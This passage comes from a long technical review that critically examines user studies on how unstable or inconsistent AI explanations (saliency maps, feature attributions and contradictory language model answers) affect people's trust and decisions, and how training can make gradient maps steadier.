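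In another part of the same study, participants made predictions with faithful charts, unfaithful charts or no explanation, and they made the fewest appropriate decisions with no explanation. Wang and colleagues interpret this as distrust of the missing explanations, but a simpler interpretation is that people predicted better when they had a chart. The measure is therefore closer to task performance than to trust, and the result for steady charts is better read as evidence that people made better decisions with them.

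The result concerns people's performance, which would make it more valuable than a finding about trust, but it rests on very few tasks. Only four of each participant's 16 tasks concerned stability, two with steady charts and two with fluctuating ones. If each task called for one prediction, a participant could score only 0%, 50% or 100% in each condition.

The statistical test treats the participants as a sample of people, so it suggests that other people would also do better on these two steady tasks than on these two fluctuating ones. It does not show that the steady charts were the reason, because the result would look the same if the students in the fluctuating tasks happened to be harder to grade. A stronger design would use many students and, for each student, show steady charts to half of the participants and fluctuating charts to the other half.

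The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited them through their own social networks, all had university degrees, and most were between 25 and 34. Teachers who use such a system every week might react differently because they know which facts matter for grades or see far more charts.

The edits probably changed the charts' faithfulness as well as their stability. The researchers made the steady charts from "high-fidelity" ones, which they had adjusted to match a ranking of the features by permutation importance. This method shuffles one feature's values among the students and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. It gives a single ranking for the whole dataset, so when a chart's weights swing widely, at least some versions of the chart must depart from that ranking. People who saw fluctuating charts may have done worse because some of the charts were wrong,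 rather than because the charts changed.

In the part of the study on faithfulness, participants made appropriate decisions about equally often with faithful and unfaithful charts. Low faithfulness alone therefore did not seem to hurt them, which gives some support to the view that fluctuation caused the harm. But the result is strange for a measure of performance, because unfaithful charts pointed to the wrong features, and Baer and colleagues found that people predicted much worse when highlights were in the wrong place. Each explanation method again had only two tasks per condition, too few to establish that faithfulness makes no difference.

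The ranking is also a doubtful standard for judging whether a chart is correct for an individual student. Past failures could matter most across the whole school but hardly at all for a student who has never failed. Decision tree models work with thresholds, so a small change in a student's absences can sometimes cross one and change the reasons for the predicted grade. A faithful chart would then have to jump. Neither the steady nor the fluctuating charts tracked the model's behavior around each student, so the experiment cannot show how people would cope with jumps that reflect the model.

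### Explanations that change after an update

*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023; a different Wang) describes a much larger set of experiments on what happens when developers update a model and its explanations change. The experiments kept the AI's predictions the same and changed only the explanations. Participants decided whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. For each case, they made their own judgement, saw the AI's prediction with the two features that contributed most to it according to SHAP, and then made a final decision.

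All participants first judged 15 cases with the same model. The cases repeated three simple patterns so people could learn what to expect. For instance, the model predicted that a mushroom was edible when its cap was fibrous and its gills were crowded. The researchers then announced that the model had been updated, and participants judged 15 more cases. The updated model made the same predictions for everyone, but its explanations differed by group. On average, they kept all, about half, or almost none of the top two features that the old model would have given.

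This is the top-$k$ overlap used in stability research, with $k=2$. For mushrooms, the average overlap was 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 in the three groups. An overlap of 0.1 is about as large a change as the one in the Integrated Gradients maps in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark.

In the mushroom experiment, participants with medium or low overlap reported more change in the explanations than those with full overlap, by about 0.2 standard deviations, although the confidence interval for low overlap just included zero. This is a weak response to explanations that had changed almost completely. The likely reason is that many participants had not learned the earlier patterns, so they could not tell that the new ones were different. Only 98 of the 361 correctly answered all three questions about what the first model would predict.

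For the loan experiments, Wang and Yin first surveyed 184 people. Most considered income, credit score and loan size relevant to default, and considered the applicant's state, the month of the loan and the month the applicant first opened a credit account irrelevant. In one experiment, the explanations before the update cited irrelevant features, so the less the new explanations overlapped with the old ones, the more sensible they were. In the other, the explanations started with sensible features, so less overlap made them less sensible.

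The table compares people whose explanations changed almost completely with people whose explanations stayed the same. The numbers are differences in how much each rating rose after the update, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Trust rating | Satisfaction rating | How often people followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
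| Loans, reasons became more sensible | 394 | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.53) | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | No reliable effect |
| Loans, reasons became less sensible | 412 | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) | No reliable effect |

The two intervals for trust just include zero. Among people who had learned all three patterns, the effects on trust were about twice as large and clearly different from zero. Their trust rose by 0.52 when the reasons became more sensible and fell by 0.52 when they became less so.

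Ratings fell only where the new reasons made less sense than the old ones, and rose where they made more sense. People seem to have judged the new explanations by what they already believed about loans. In the mushroom experiment, where most people had no beliefs to compare the explanations with, a near-total change made no detectable difference to trust or satisfaction. If people disliked change for its own sake, ratings should have fallen in all three experiments.

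None of the changes reliably affected how often people's final decisions matched the AI's. Anyone looking only at the ratings in the loan experiments would have wrongly expected behaviour to change. The experiments also do not show whether explanations helped people make better decisions, because agreeing with the AI is only useful when the AI is right.

This situation differs from ordinary instability because the researchers told people that the model had been updated, which gave them a harmless reason for the change. Among participants who had learned the patterns, those who noticed more change in the explanations also tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an updated model to be better, much as they expect a new version of a product to be better. A clinician who sees the heatmap move after a trivial change to a scan has not been told of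 any update, and so does not have this reason to view the change favorably.

The change also happened only once. After the update, participants saw 15 cases explained by a single new model, so they could learn its patterns. An unstable attribution method can change its reasons from one case to the next, so people have no consistent pattern to learn. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a visible change in reasons does not automatically destroy trust, but weaker evidence about what happens when the reasons keep changing.

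### Two models with different reasons

When asked directly, experts say they want consistent explanations. The doctoral thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) reports interviews that Swamy and several collaborators held with 20 learning scientists, people who study how students learn. The first five interviews were pilots, and the results come from the other 15. All the experts had more than five years of experience and had worked as both teachers and researchers.

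The experts imagined using an AI model in three jobs and rated from 1 to 5 how important consistent explanations would be in each. The average rating was 3.66 for a tutor who plans one student's work each week, 4.53 for a schoolteacher who uses the model four times a week to help groups of students, and 4.8 for a principal who uses it once a semester to allocate resources.

The experts rated consistency highly, but they also gave high ratings to four other qualities, including faithfulness and whether an explanation suggests something to do. Across the three jobs, consistency scored only about 0.1 points higher than the others. The interviews show that experts consider consistency important, but give little reason to think they would choose it over faithfulness if they had to pick one.

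The experts then imagined teaching a course with more than 100 students and relying on two sources of information to find out who was struggling. In one version, the sources were human teaching assistants. In the other, they were two models with the same architecture, each 96.65% accurate, that had the same information as the assistants.

Each expert considered three students in each version. For one student, the two sources made the same prediction for slightly different reasons. For another, they made the same prediction for completely different reasons. For a third, both the predictions and the reasons differed. The experts could trust both sources, one or neither.

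They trusted fewer models as the explanations diverged, and considerably fewer when the reasons became completely different, but the number of teaching assistants they trusted stayed about the same. All 15 found it believable that two assistants could agree about a student for different reasons, but three could not imagine this happening with two models of the same kind. One expert explained that people "tolerate more error margin to humans than models".

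The comparison with teaching assistants is the most useful feature of this study. The scenarios differed in more than consistency. In the one with completely different reasons, one source also gave more practical advice, and in the last one, the sources made different predictions. Either difference could make people trust fewer sources, but both were also present with the assistants, whom the experts continued to trust. The experts seem to have been bothered by disagreement between models in particular, though 15 people are too few to be sure.

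The experts chose fewer facts about a student to act on as the explanations diverged, but they did not stop using the models. Some acted on a model's reasons even though they had said that they did not trust that model. Stated trust and behaviour also differed in Wang and Yin's loan experiments.

The inconsistent explanations in these interviews came from two different models describing the same student. Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the same model runs on slightly different data. A method could therefore be perfectly stable for each model and still give a teacher two conflicting reports.

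Swamy shows that such conflicts can easily happen in practice. The researchers trained five neural networks to predict which students would pass an online course on signal processing. The networks differed only in their random starting values and were about equally accurate. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the time students spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one network and zero in another.

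Each of these explanations might correctly describe its own network. If so, their disagreement is useful because it means the data support more than one account of why a student is likely to fail. Knowing this gives a teacher a good reason to talk to the student before deciding what to do, which a single confident explanation would not provide.

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a review of problems with explainable AI, cites user studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust. As a result, some rejected the system or chose among the explanations on doubtful grounds. The review also notes that disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty when the explanations are faithful. Hiding the disagreement is also risky, since a dishonest developer could pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable.

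### Contradictory answers from language models

Language models make inconsistency easy to see because they can give different answers to the same question. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects readers. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science and gave them one, two or three passages prepared with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany, but they were otherwise as similar as possible. A reader's set could be consistently right, consistently wrong or contradictory.

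Readers then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. Those who read contradictory passages rated it lower. In a regression that adjusted for other differences between readers and passages, the coefficient for inconsistency was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.09).

People were also less likely to adopt the AI's answer when the passages contradicted each other. Among people whose own first guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 of 57 switched to that answer when the passages were consistent. When two of three passages agreed and one contradicted them, only 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. This is the clearest sign in these studies that visible inconsistency changes what people do. Switching less often is reasonable here, because a source that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once.

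Lee and colleagues also report that inconsistency improved comprehension (coefficient 0.13, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). They attribute this to contradictions making people read more carefully. Several readers described doing so, including one who said that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". Comprehension improved on the question about the main answer and on one about a detail that varied between the passages, but not on one about a detail that all the passages shared.

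This result needs more caution than the others. The researchers scored the main answer against the truth, so someone who read two passages about Germany and accurately reported what they said was marked wrong. "Comprehension" here partly means ending up with the right answer, which depends on how many of the passages were correct.

For readers of two passages, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of having half the passages correct, because every contradictory pair contained one right and one wrong passage, and every consistent pair was either both right or both wrong. With three passages, the majority could be right or wrong, so the two effects can be separated. Among those readers, inconsistency had no significant effect on comprehension.

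The unadjusted averages do not show a gain either. Average comprehension was similar in the consistent and contradictory groups, which saw the same proportion of correct passages overall because each arrangement of passages had the same number of readers. It is safer to conclude that contradictions did not reduce comprehension than that they improved it.

Later work gives better evidence that inconsistency can help people avoid mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers generated Theta's responses with newer systems. Theta was wrong half the time, and some of its wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans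 live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. Each question had only two possible answers, so the share of correct answers almost doubled, from 16.7% to 30.3%.

Kim and colleagues found the contradictions rather than creating them for the experiment, which is a weakness. Contradictions appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for correct ones. Those three questions may have been easier for other reasons, and the experiment could not show whether a contradiction would have led people to reject a correct answer. The contradictions also gave people the information they needed to correct the error, since anyone who compared the two populations could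 see that Brazil had about half.

### From texts to attributions

These findings apply only partly to feature attributions. The most important difference is that stability research usually concerns cases where the model's output stays the same and only the explanation changes. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the answers themselves contradicted each other, so one had to be false, and readers were right to lower their opinion of the AI. But as Ghorbani and colleagues argued, two different attributions for two slightly different images can both be correct. Someone who trusts the attribution method less because the attributions differ may therefore be faulting it for describing the model accurately.

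People may also react less when the answer stays the same. In interviews reported in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), five people saw repeated answers to the question of whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and why. The main answer was always the same, but the responses varied in structure and in the focus of their reasons. At least two people said their trust had not fallen. One of them took ten matching answers as a sign that the AI was drawing on a reliable source, and another said they "wouldn't even check Google".

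This is the closest the language model studies come to an unstable attribution, in which the output stays the same but the reasons change. The participants seem to have paid attention to the output and treated the differences in the reasons as unimportant. Five interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is, but it fits the mushroom experiment, in which people with little knowledge of the subject kept following an AI whose predictions stayed the same while its stated reasons changed almost completely.

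Texts are also easier to check than attributions. A reader can compare two population figures or judge which passage sounds more plausible. Someone who cannot read X-rays has no similar way to compare two heatmaps that highlight different parts of one, and even a radiologist can judge only whether each area looks relevant to the diagnosis, not whether the model used it. Inconsistent texts can therefore help a person find the right answer, while inconsistent attributions may serve only as a warning that something is uncertain. Whether that warning is useful depends on whether attributions change more often when the model is wrong, which none of these experiments tested.

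## Three saliency methods compared on people and on metrics

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME. They computed seven common metrics for the maps, including average sensitivity, a measure of stability, and tested how well people could judge an image classifier from the same maps. This allowed them to test directly whether stability matters, and they expected more stable maps to help people more.

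### Judging a classifier from three maps

The analysis covers 166 graduates in information or communication technology, chosen because they may well have to check AI models at work. About half had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one method, with about 55 people per method.

Participants first read how to interpret their type of map and had to pass a short comprehension test. The instructions gave the rule of thumb that the classifier probably works well if the maps highlight distinctive features of the object, such as a cat's face, and may work badly if they highlight something else.

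The classifier was a standard ResNet50. The researchers randomly chose 12 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the photographs in that class the classifier gets right. They then looked at six more photographs from the class and picked the ones they thought it would classify correctly. After all 12 classes, they rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in both the maps and the classifier.

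The main performance measure is the distance between a participant's estimate and the classifier's true accuracy for the class. A participant who estimated 70% when the true accuracy was 90% had an error of 20 points.

### Results for the three methods

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
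| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average sensitivity (lower means more stable) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. The confidence intervals rule out large differences but not modest ones, of up to about 0.4 points in trust.

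People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, although its ratings gave no reason to choose it over the other two methods. Their average error was 2.2 points smaller than with Guided Backpropagation (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2) and 3.2 points smaller than with LIME (1.3 to 5.1). Guided Backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly. On single photographs, people with Grad-CAM made significantly fewer mistakes than people with LIME, but not significantly fewer than people with Guided Backpropagation.

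Sensitivity would have been no better a guide to usefulness. LIME had the lowest sensitivity, making it the most stable method by this metric, but people made the largest errors with it. Grad-CAM's sensitivity was only 1% higher than LIME's, and people did best with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation's sensitivity was more than 80% higher than either of theirs, but its users' average error was between those of the other two groups. If stability determined usefulness, Grad-CAM and LIME should have been about equally helpful and Guided Backpropagation clearly worse.

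It's also doubtful that these sensitivity scores are comparable across methods. Kares and colleagues computed them with Quantus, a software toolkit that lets users choose how much noise to add to the images and whether to rescale the maps first. Without rescaling, doubling every value in a map would double its sensitivity, although the heatmap would look the same. Kares and colleagues do not report their settings, so some of the gap between Guided Backpropagation and the other methods could come from differences in the scale of their maps. If so, readers can't tell from the scores which method is the most stable, and they still have no reason to choose a method by its score.

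Grad-CAM's advantage may be partly due to how the maps were displayed. The researchers laid the Grad-CAM heatmaps over clearly visible photographs, whereas the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. All groups could see the original photographs directly above the maps, but people without a clear overlay had to match the two pictures in their heads. Kares and colleagues suspect that this had little effect, because people did not trust or like the other maps any less. This is weak evidence, since ratings often failed to match performance, both in earlier experiments and in this one. However, they also cite an earlier study by Morrison and colleagues (2023), in which Grad-CAM also beat LIME in a guessing game.

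None of the methods helped people much. Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37% to 40% on single photographs as only slightly better than chance, and even that may overstate how well people did. ResNet50 classifies about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs in the experiment were typical, a person who ignored the maps and marked every photograph as correct would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods was better than no map.

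### The other six metrics

Three of the other metrics measure faithfulness by changing pixels in order of their scores. Deletion blacks out the highest-scoring pixels first, and a rapid fall in the model's confidence suggests the map gave high scores to the pixels that mattered. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Monotonicity measures how closely the gain in confidence follows the scores as pixels are restored. Sparseness and entropy measure how concise a map is. The last metric, localisation, is the share of a map's total score that falls inside hand-drawn boxes around the object.

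Kares and colleagues count Guided Backpropagation as best on four of the seven metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME only on sensitivity. They treat a low sparseness score as good, which gives Grad-CAM one of its two wins. But the Quantus toolkit measures sparseness with the Gini index, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the total score. The Quantus documentation lists higher values as better. If they used the Quantus version unchanged, Guided Backpropagation was best on five metrics and Grad-CAM on one. That would strengthen their main finding that the method with the best metrics was not the one that helped people most.

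### Higher sensitivity and smaller errors

We can learn little about stability from the averages for three methods, because the methods also differ in many other ways. Kares and colleagues therefore tested, within each method, whether people made smaller errors on classes with more stable maps. They measured stability for each class by averaging the sensitivity of its three maps.

They found the opposite for Grad-CAM and LIME. People's estimates were closer to the truth for classes with less stable maps.

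| Method | Coefficient for sensitivity | Change in error when sensitivity is 0.01 higher | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −305.6 | 3.1 points smaller | Yes |
| LIME | −95.0 | 1.0 points smaller | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | −1.6 | 0.02 points smaller | No |

The coefficients look large because they give the change in error for an increase of 1 in sensitivity, which is more than Grad-CAM's average score. For Grad-CAM, a more realistic increase of 0.01 was associated with an error about 3 points lower, a difference as large as the gap between Grad-CAM and LIME.

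This effect is suspiciously large for such a small change. Grad-CAM users had an average error of 18 points, so the model would predict zero error for any class whose sensitivity was just 0.06 above average. If the line fits the data at all, the result must depend on differences of a few hundredths between classes.

Grad-CAM's slope also can't hold between methods. Guided Backpropagation's sensitivity was 0.76 higher than Grad-CAM's, so at that slope the average error would fall by 233 points, to far below zero. Kares and colleagues still conclude that people tend to benefit from more sensitive saliency methods. Their models compare classes within a method, so even a sound result would not show that a more sensitive method is more helpful.

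Kares and colleagues suggest that higher sensitivity may let people see how well a map reacts to even the smallest changes. This explanation does not fit the task, because participants never saw a map before and after a small change.

A modified version of the explanation is more plausible. Maps that react strongly to noise might also differ more from one photograph to the next, and those differences might contain information about the classifier. People could see them without seeing a perturbed image. To test this, the researchers would first have to confirm that the effect is real, then measure how much the three maps for each class differed and check whether people's estimates were more accurate when the maps differed more.

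### Hundreds of estimates but only 12 classes

Each group made about 660 estimates, but everyone in a group saw the same maps, so those estimates involve only 12 different values of sensitivity. The sample size for studying how sensitivity relates to error across classes is therefore closer to 12 than to 660. More participants would make the average error for each class more precise but would not add classes.

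The statistical model did not take this into account. In symbols, it was

$$y_{pc}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_c+u_p+\varepsilon_{pc},$$

where $y_{pc}$ is the error of participant $p$ on class $c$, $s_c$ is the average sensitivity of the maps for that class, and $\varepsilon_{pc}$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The term $u_p$, called a random intercept, allows for the fact that some people are better at the task than others. There was no matching term for classes, although some classes are surely harder to judge than others for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. A model that allows for both would be

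$$y_{pc}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_c+u_p+v_c+\varepsilon_{pc},$$

where $v_c$ is the extra difficulty or ease of class $c$.

The student-grade experiment had a similar weakness, because its results came from only a few students' records. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that researchers who want to generalise beyond their test items must treat the items as a sample, just like the participants.

Leaving out $v_c$ makes the estimate of $\beta_1$ look more precise than it is. If $m$ people judge each class, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in errors (after allowing for differences between people) comes from the classes, the standard error is too small by a factor of about

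$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the classes account for a fifth of that variation. With 55 people per group, the factor is $\sqrt{1+54\times0.2}\approx3.4$, which would raise a test's false positive rate from the intended 5% to more than 50%. Kares and colleagues do not report the actual share, so this is only an illustration, but an ordinary difference between classes could easily pass for an effect of sensitivity.

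The problem is well known in brain imaging, where researchers often show many people the same small set of pictures. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* surveyed 100 articles and judged that more than 60 clearly needed a term in their statistical models for the pictures or other stimuli. Adding one often cut the standardised effects by half or more.

Twelve classes would have been enough to include the missing term. In simulations of ecological data, *Fixed or random?* found that the number of groups made little difference to the false positive rate once there were at least five. Including the term would have shown the uncertainty about sensitivity, though it would not have added information about sensitivity.

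A simpler check is to average the errors for each class and correlate the 12 averages with the 12 sensitivity scores. The correlation would have to be above about 0.58 or below about -0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Kares and colleagues do not report these correlations, so it is unclear whether their result would be significant by this check.

The comparison between methods has a milder form of the same weakness. The researchers averaged each person's 12 errors before comparing the groups, which treats the people as a sample but the classes as fixed. Their tests support the conclusion that Grad-CAM was more helpful for these 12 classes and 36 photographs. With 12 different classes, its lead could be larger or disappear.

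### Twenty-one tests

Kares and colleagues ran a separate model for each of the seven metrics in each of the three groups, or 21 in all. Twelve of the 21 gave significant results. If no metric was related to people's errors and the tests were sound, about one would be significant by chance.

Multiple testing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but it could if the standard errors are also too small. Many of the results are also hard to reconcile with each other. For Guided Backpropagation, maps that were more faithful were associated with smaller errors when faithfulness was measured by deletion, but with larger errors when it was measured by monotonicity. Maps that were more concise, as measured by entropy, were associated with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation but larger errors for Grad-CAM. People may use the methods in different ways, but chance differences among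 12 classes would produce similar inconsistencies.

Kares and colleagues call seven of the 12 significant results unexpected because a better score went with larger errors. Two of the seven concern sparseness, but these were in the expected direction, since higher sparseness is better in Quantus. Five unexpected results remain, including the two for sensitivity.

A common way to correct for 21 tests is to require a p-value below 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. Kares and colleagues report only whether each p-value was below 0.05, so readers cannot tell whether either sensitivity result meets this stricter threshold. In the simpler check with 12 class averages, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.79 to meet it.

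The coefficient for sensitivity was negative in all three groups, which gives the finding some support. But the groups judged the same 12 classes with the same true accuracies, so the three results are not independent. A single class that happened to be easy to judge and had slightly unstable maps could push the result in the same direction in more than one group.

The class scores may be unreliable too, because each one averages only three maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that faithfulness metrics can be statistically unreliable on individual maps, but did not show the same for sensitivity. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) concluded that existing evaluations do not compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully. Where a conclusion depends on differences of a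 few hundredths, choosing three other photographs per class might reorder the classes.

### Class difficulty as a common cause

Even with perfect statistics, a relationship across classes would not show that sensitivity helps people. Some classes are harder for the classifier than others, which could affect both the maps and the size of people's errors.

A regression could give almost exactly the Grad-CAM result even if people learned nothing from the maps. Suppose they guess 75% for every class. If the classifier is right 80% of the time in one class and 40% in another, their errors are 5 and 35 points. Suppose also that the maps have a sensitivity of 0.96 for the easier class and 0.86 for the harder one, perhaps because the two classes contain different kinds of objects. The error then falls by 30 points as sensitivity rises by 0.10, which is a coefficient of −300.

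Two findings make this possibility worth taking seriously. Müller found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results of saliency map studies. Zhang and his co-authors, one of whom also worked on the user study, concluded that saliency maps do not contain enough information to explain a network's accuracy. People who cannot tell the accuracy from a map have to guess, so the size of their errors depends mostly on how far the true accuracy is from their usual guess.

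A common cause of this kind need not affect all three methods equally. Guided Backpropagation showed no significant relationship between sensitivity and error, possibly because its maps depend only weakly on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) identified this problem in some saliency methods. The sensitivity of Guided Backpropagation's maps might then reflect the photographs more than the classifier's difficulty with them. This is speculation, and if chance produced the effect in the other two groups, its absence in this one needs no explanation.

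The same doubt applies to localisation, which Kares and colleagues consider one of the more promising metrics. Participants' errors were smaller for classes whose maps concentrated on the object, significantly so with Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. The instructions told participants to treat such maps as a sign of a good classifier, so these maps probably raised their estimates. Higher estimates would usually be close to the truth for a classifier that is usually right, whether or not the location of the highlight was related to the classifier's accuracy on that class.

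This is hard to resolve because the outcome is absolute error, which does not show whether a person guessed too high or too low. Someone who gives the same sensible estimate every time can also score well without distinguishing the classes the classifier handles well from those it handles badly. A more informative measure would be whether people gave higher estimates for the classes on which the classifier was more accurate. If their estimates followed the true accuracies more closely when the maps were less stable, class difficulty would be a much less convincing explanation.

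### Which conclusions hold up

The claim that people benefit from less stable maps is not well supported. It depends on small differences among 12 classes, an analysis that probably overstates its precision, and an explanation that assumes people could see something they were never shown. The result is not evidence that stability helps either, since none of the three coefficients suggested that it does.

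The broader conclusion that these metrics cannot replace user studies is better supported. It requires only that the metrics have not been shown to predict performance, and Colin and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that faithfulness metrics poorly predicted how useful maps were to people. A developer who picked a method by its average sensitivity to help people judge this classifier would have chosen LIME by a tiny margin and got the worst result of the three.

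Reanalyzing the existing data could settle some of the doubts. Adding each class's true accuracy and a random intercept for class to the model would show how much of the relationship remains. Nobody appears to have published such a reanalysis or repeated the experiment with more classes.

A new experiment could avoid the problem of class difficulty by showing some people more stable maps and others less stable maps of the same photographs. The maps should come from the same method, have the same colours and background, and be equally faithful.

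## Training image classifiers to give steadier maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) varied the steadiness of a single attribution method's maps by changing how they trained the classifier. They measured the stability of several models' attribution maps and asked people to rate the plain gradient maps. The approach fits Ghorbani and colleagues' view that fragile maps reflect a property of the network. Its drawback is that the maps explain different models, which may differ in more than the stability of their maps.

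### How curvature limits stability

A gradient is the slope of the class score, so a gradient map changes between two nearby images only if the slope changes. Curvature measures how fast a slope changes. Bhusal and colleagues work out the connection for a network with a single layer, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum $s$ through a smooth activation function $H$:

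$$F(x)=H(s),\qquad s=w\cdot x .$$

By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$e(x)=H'(s)\,w .$$

Every pixel's score is its weight times the same number, the slope of $H$ at $s$. For a neighbouring image $x'$ with the sum $s'$, the map therefore changes by

$$\|e(x')-e(x)\|=|H'(s')-H'(s)|\,\|w\| .$$

Two standard results turn this into an upper limit. By the mean value theorem, the slope of $H$ changes by at most $\max|H''|$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that distance, $|w\cdot(x'-x)|$, is at most $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Together they give

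$$\|e(x')-e(x)\|\le \max|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\| .$$

Dividing both sides by $\|x'-x\|$ shows that the local Lipschitz estimate can never exceed $\max|H''|\,\|w\|^2$.

Suppose an image has two pixels with weights 3 and 4, so $\|w\|=5$, and $H$ is the S-shaped logistic function, whose second derivative never exceeds about 0.096. The gradient can then change by at most $0.096\times25\approx2.4$ times as much as the image does, so changing the image by 0.05 changes the gradient by at most about 0.12. Doubling both weights would quadruple this limit.

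For Integrated Gradients with baseline $b$, the limit has an extra term:

$$\|e(x')-e(x)\|\le\Big(\max|H'|\,\|w\|+\tfrac12\max|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-b\|\Big)\|x'-x\| .$$

The extra term appears because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the scores can change even in a linear model, which has no curvature. The factor of one half comes from averaging along the path, because a point halfway between the baseline and the image moves half as far as the image does.

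These limits prove little about real image classifiers. In the single-layer model, all gradients are multiples of $w$, so with a logistic activation, switching to a nearby image can make the map fainter or stronger but cannot move the highlight. Software that rescales each heatmap to its own range would show the same heatmap for both images. In a deep network, the matrix of second derivatives can also change the gradient's direction, which is the kind of change people could see.

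Many image networks also use an activation called ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. The kinks produce the flat pieces that Ghorbani and colleagues described, and the formula does not apply at the edges of those pieces, where the gradient jumps. The analysis is best read as a reason to try training methods that make a network smoother, but whether those methods work has to be tested.

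### Adversarial training and blurred feature maps

Adversarial training is the best-known method of this kind. Engineers developed it to protect classifiers from attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to change its label. The training program looks for the most damaging small change to each image and then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

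Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. The change $\delta$ may move each pixel value by at most $r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. Bhusal and colleagues searched for $\delta$ by nudging the pixels in the direction that raised the loss, 40 times for each smaller image and 20 times for each larger one.

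The formula affects attributions indirectly, although they don't appear in it. Han, Nebelung and colleagues explain this in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) by approximating the loss near an image. For small changes to the image, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus two terms, one that depends on that loss's slope and one that depends on its curvature. Training against the worst case reduces both terms.

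Measurements on ordinary photographs support this account. In experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, adversarial training reduced ResNet50's worst-case sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21. Accuracy was 78%, compared with 77% for ordinary training. Their sensitivity score does not depend on the gradients' length, so the improvement cannot come from the maps becoming fainter.

The benefit may not extend to every kind of map. Some image models, called transformers, compute attention weights that measure how much each part of an image draws on the others, and researchers often display these weights as explanations. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that methods for steadying gradients often fail to steady attention maps. The weights for each part must add up to 1, and training with a high learning rate can concentrate them on a few places, which leaves more room for an attack to shift them.

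Bhusal and colleagues also added a small block that blurs the network's feature maps during both training and use. The block averages each cell with its eight neighbours. The network then combines the blurred maps with one another and adds the result to the originals. They expected the blurring to remove abrupt local changes that make the gradient unstable, and the original maps to preserve the detail needed for classification.

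They compared three versions of each classifier: one with ordinary ("natural") training, one with adversarial training, and one with both adversarial training and the smoothing block. The images came from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNette (ten easily recognised ImageNet classes). For each collection, they averaged the stability scores over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

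### Steadier on one measure, less steady on the other

The researchers tested input-side stability by adding random noise to images without changing their predicted class. As measured by SSIM, the naturally trained models' maps changed most, the adversarially trained models' maps changed less, and the smoothed models' maps changed least, especially with heavier noise.

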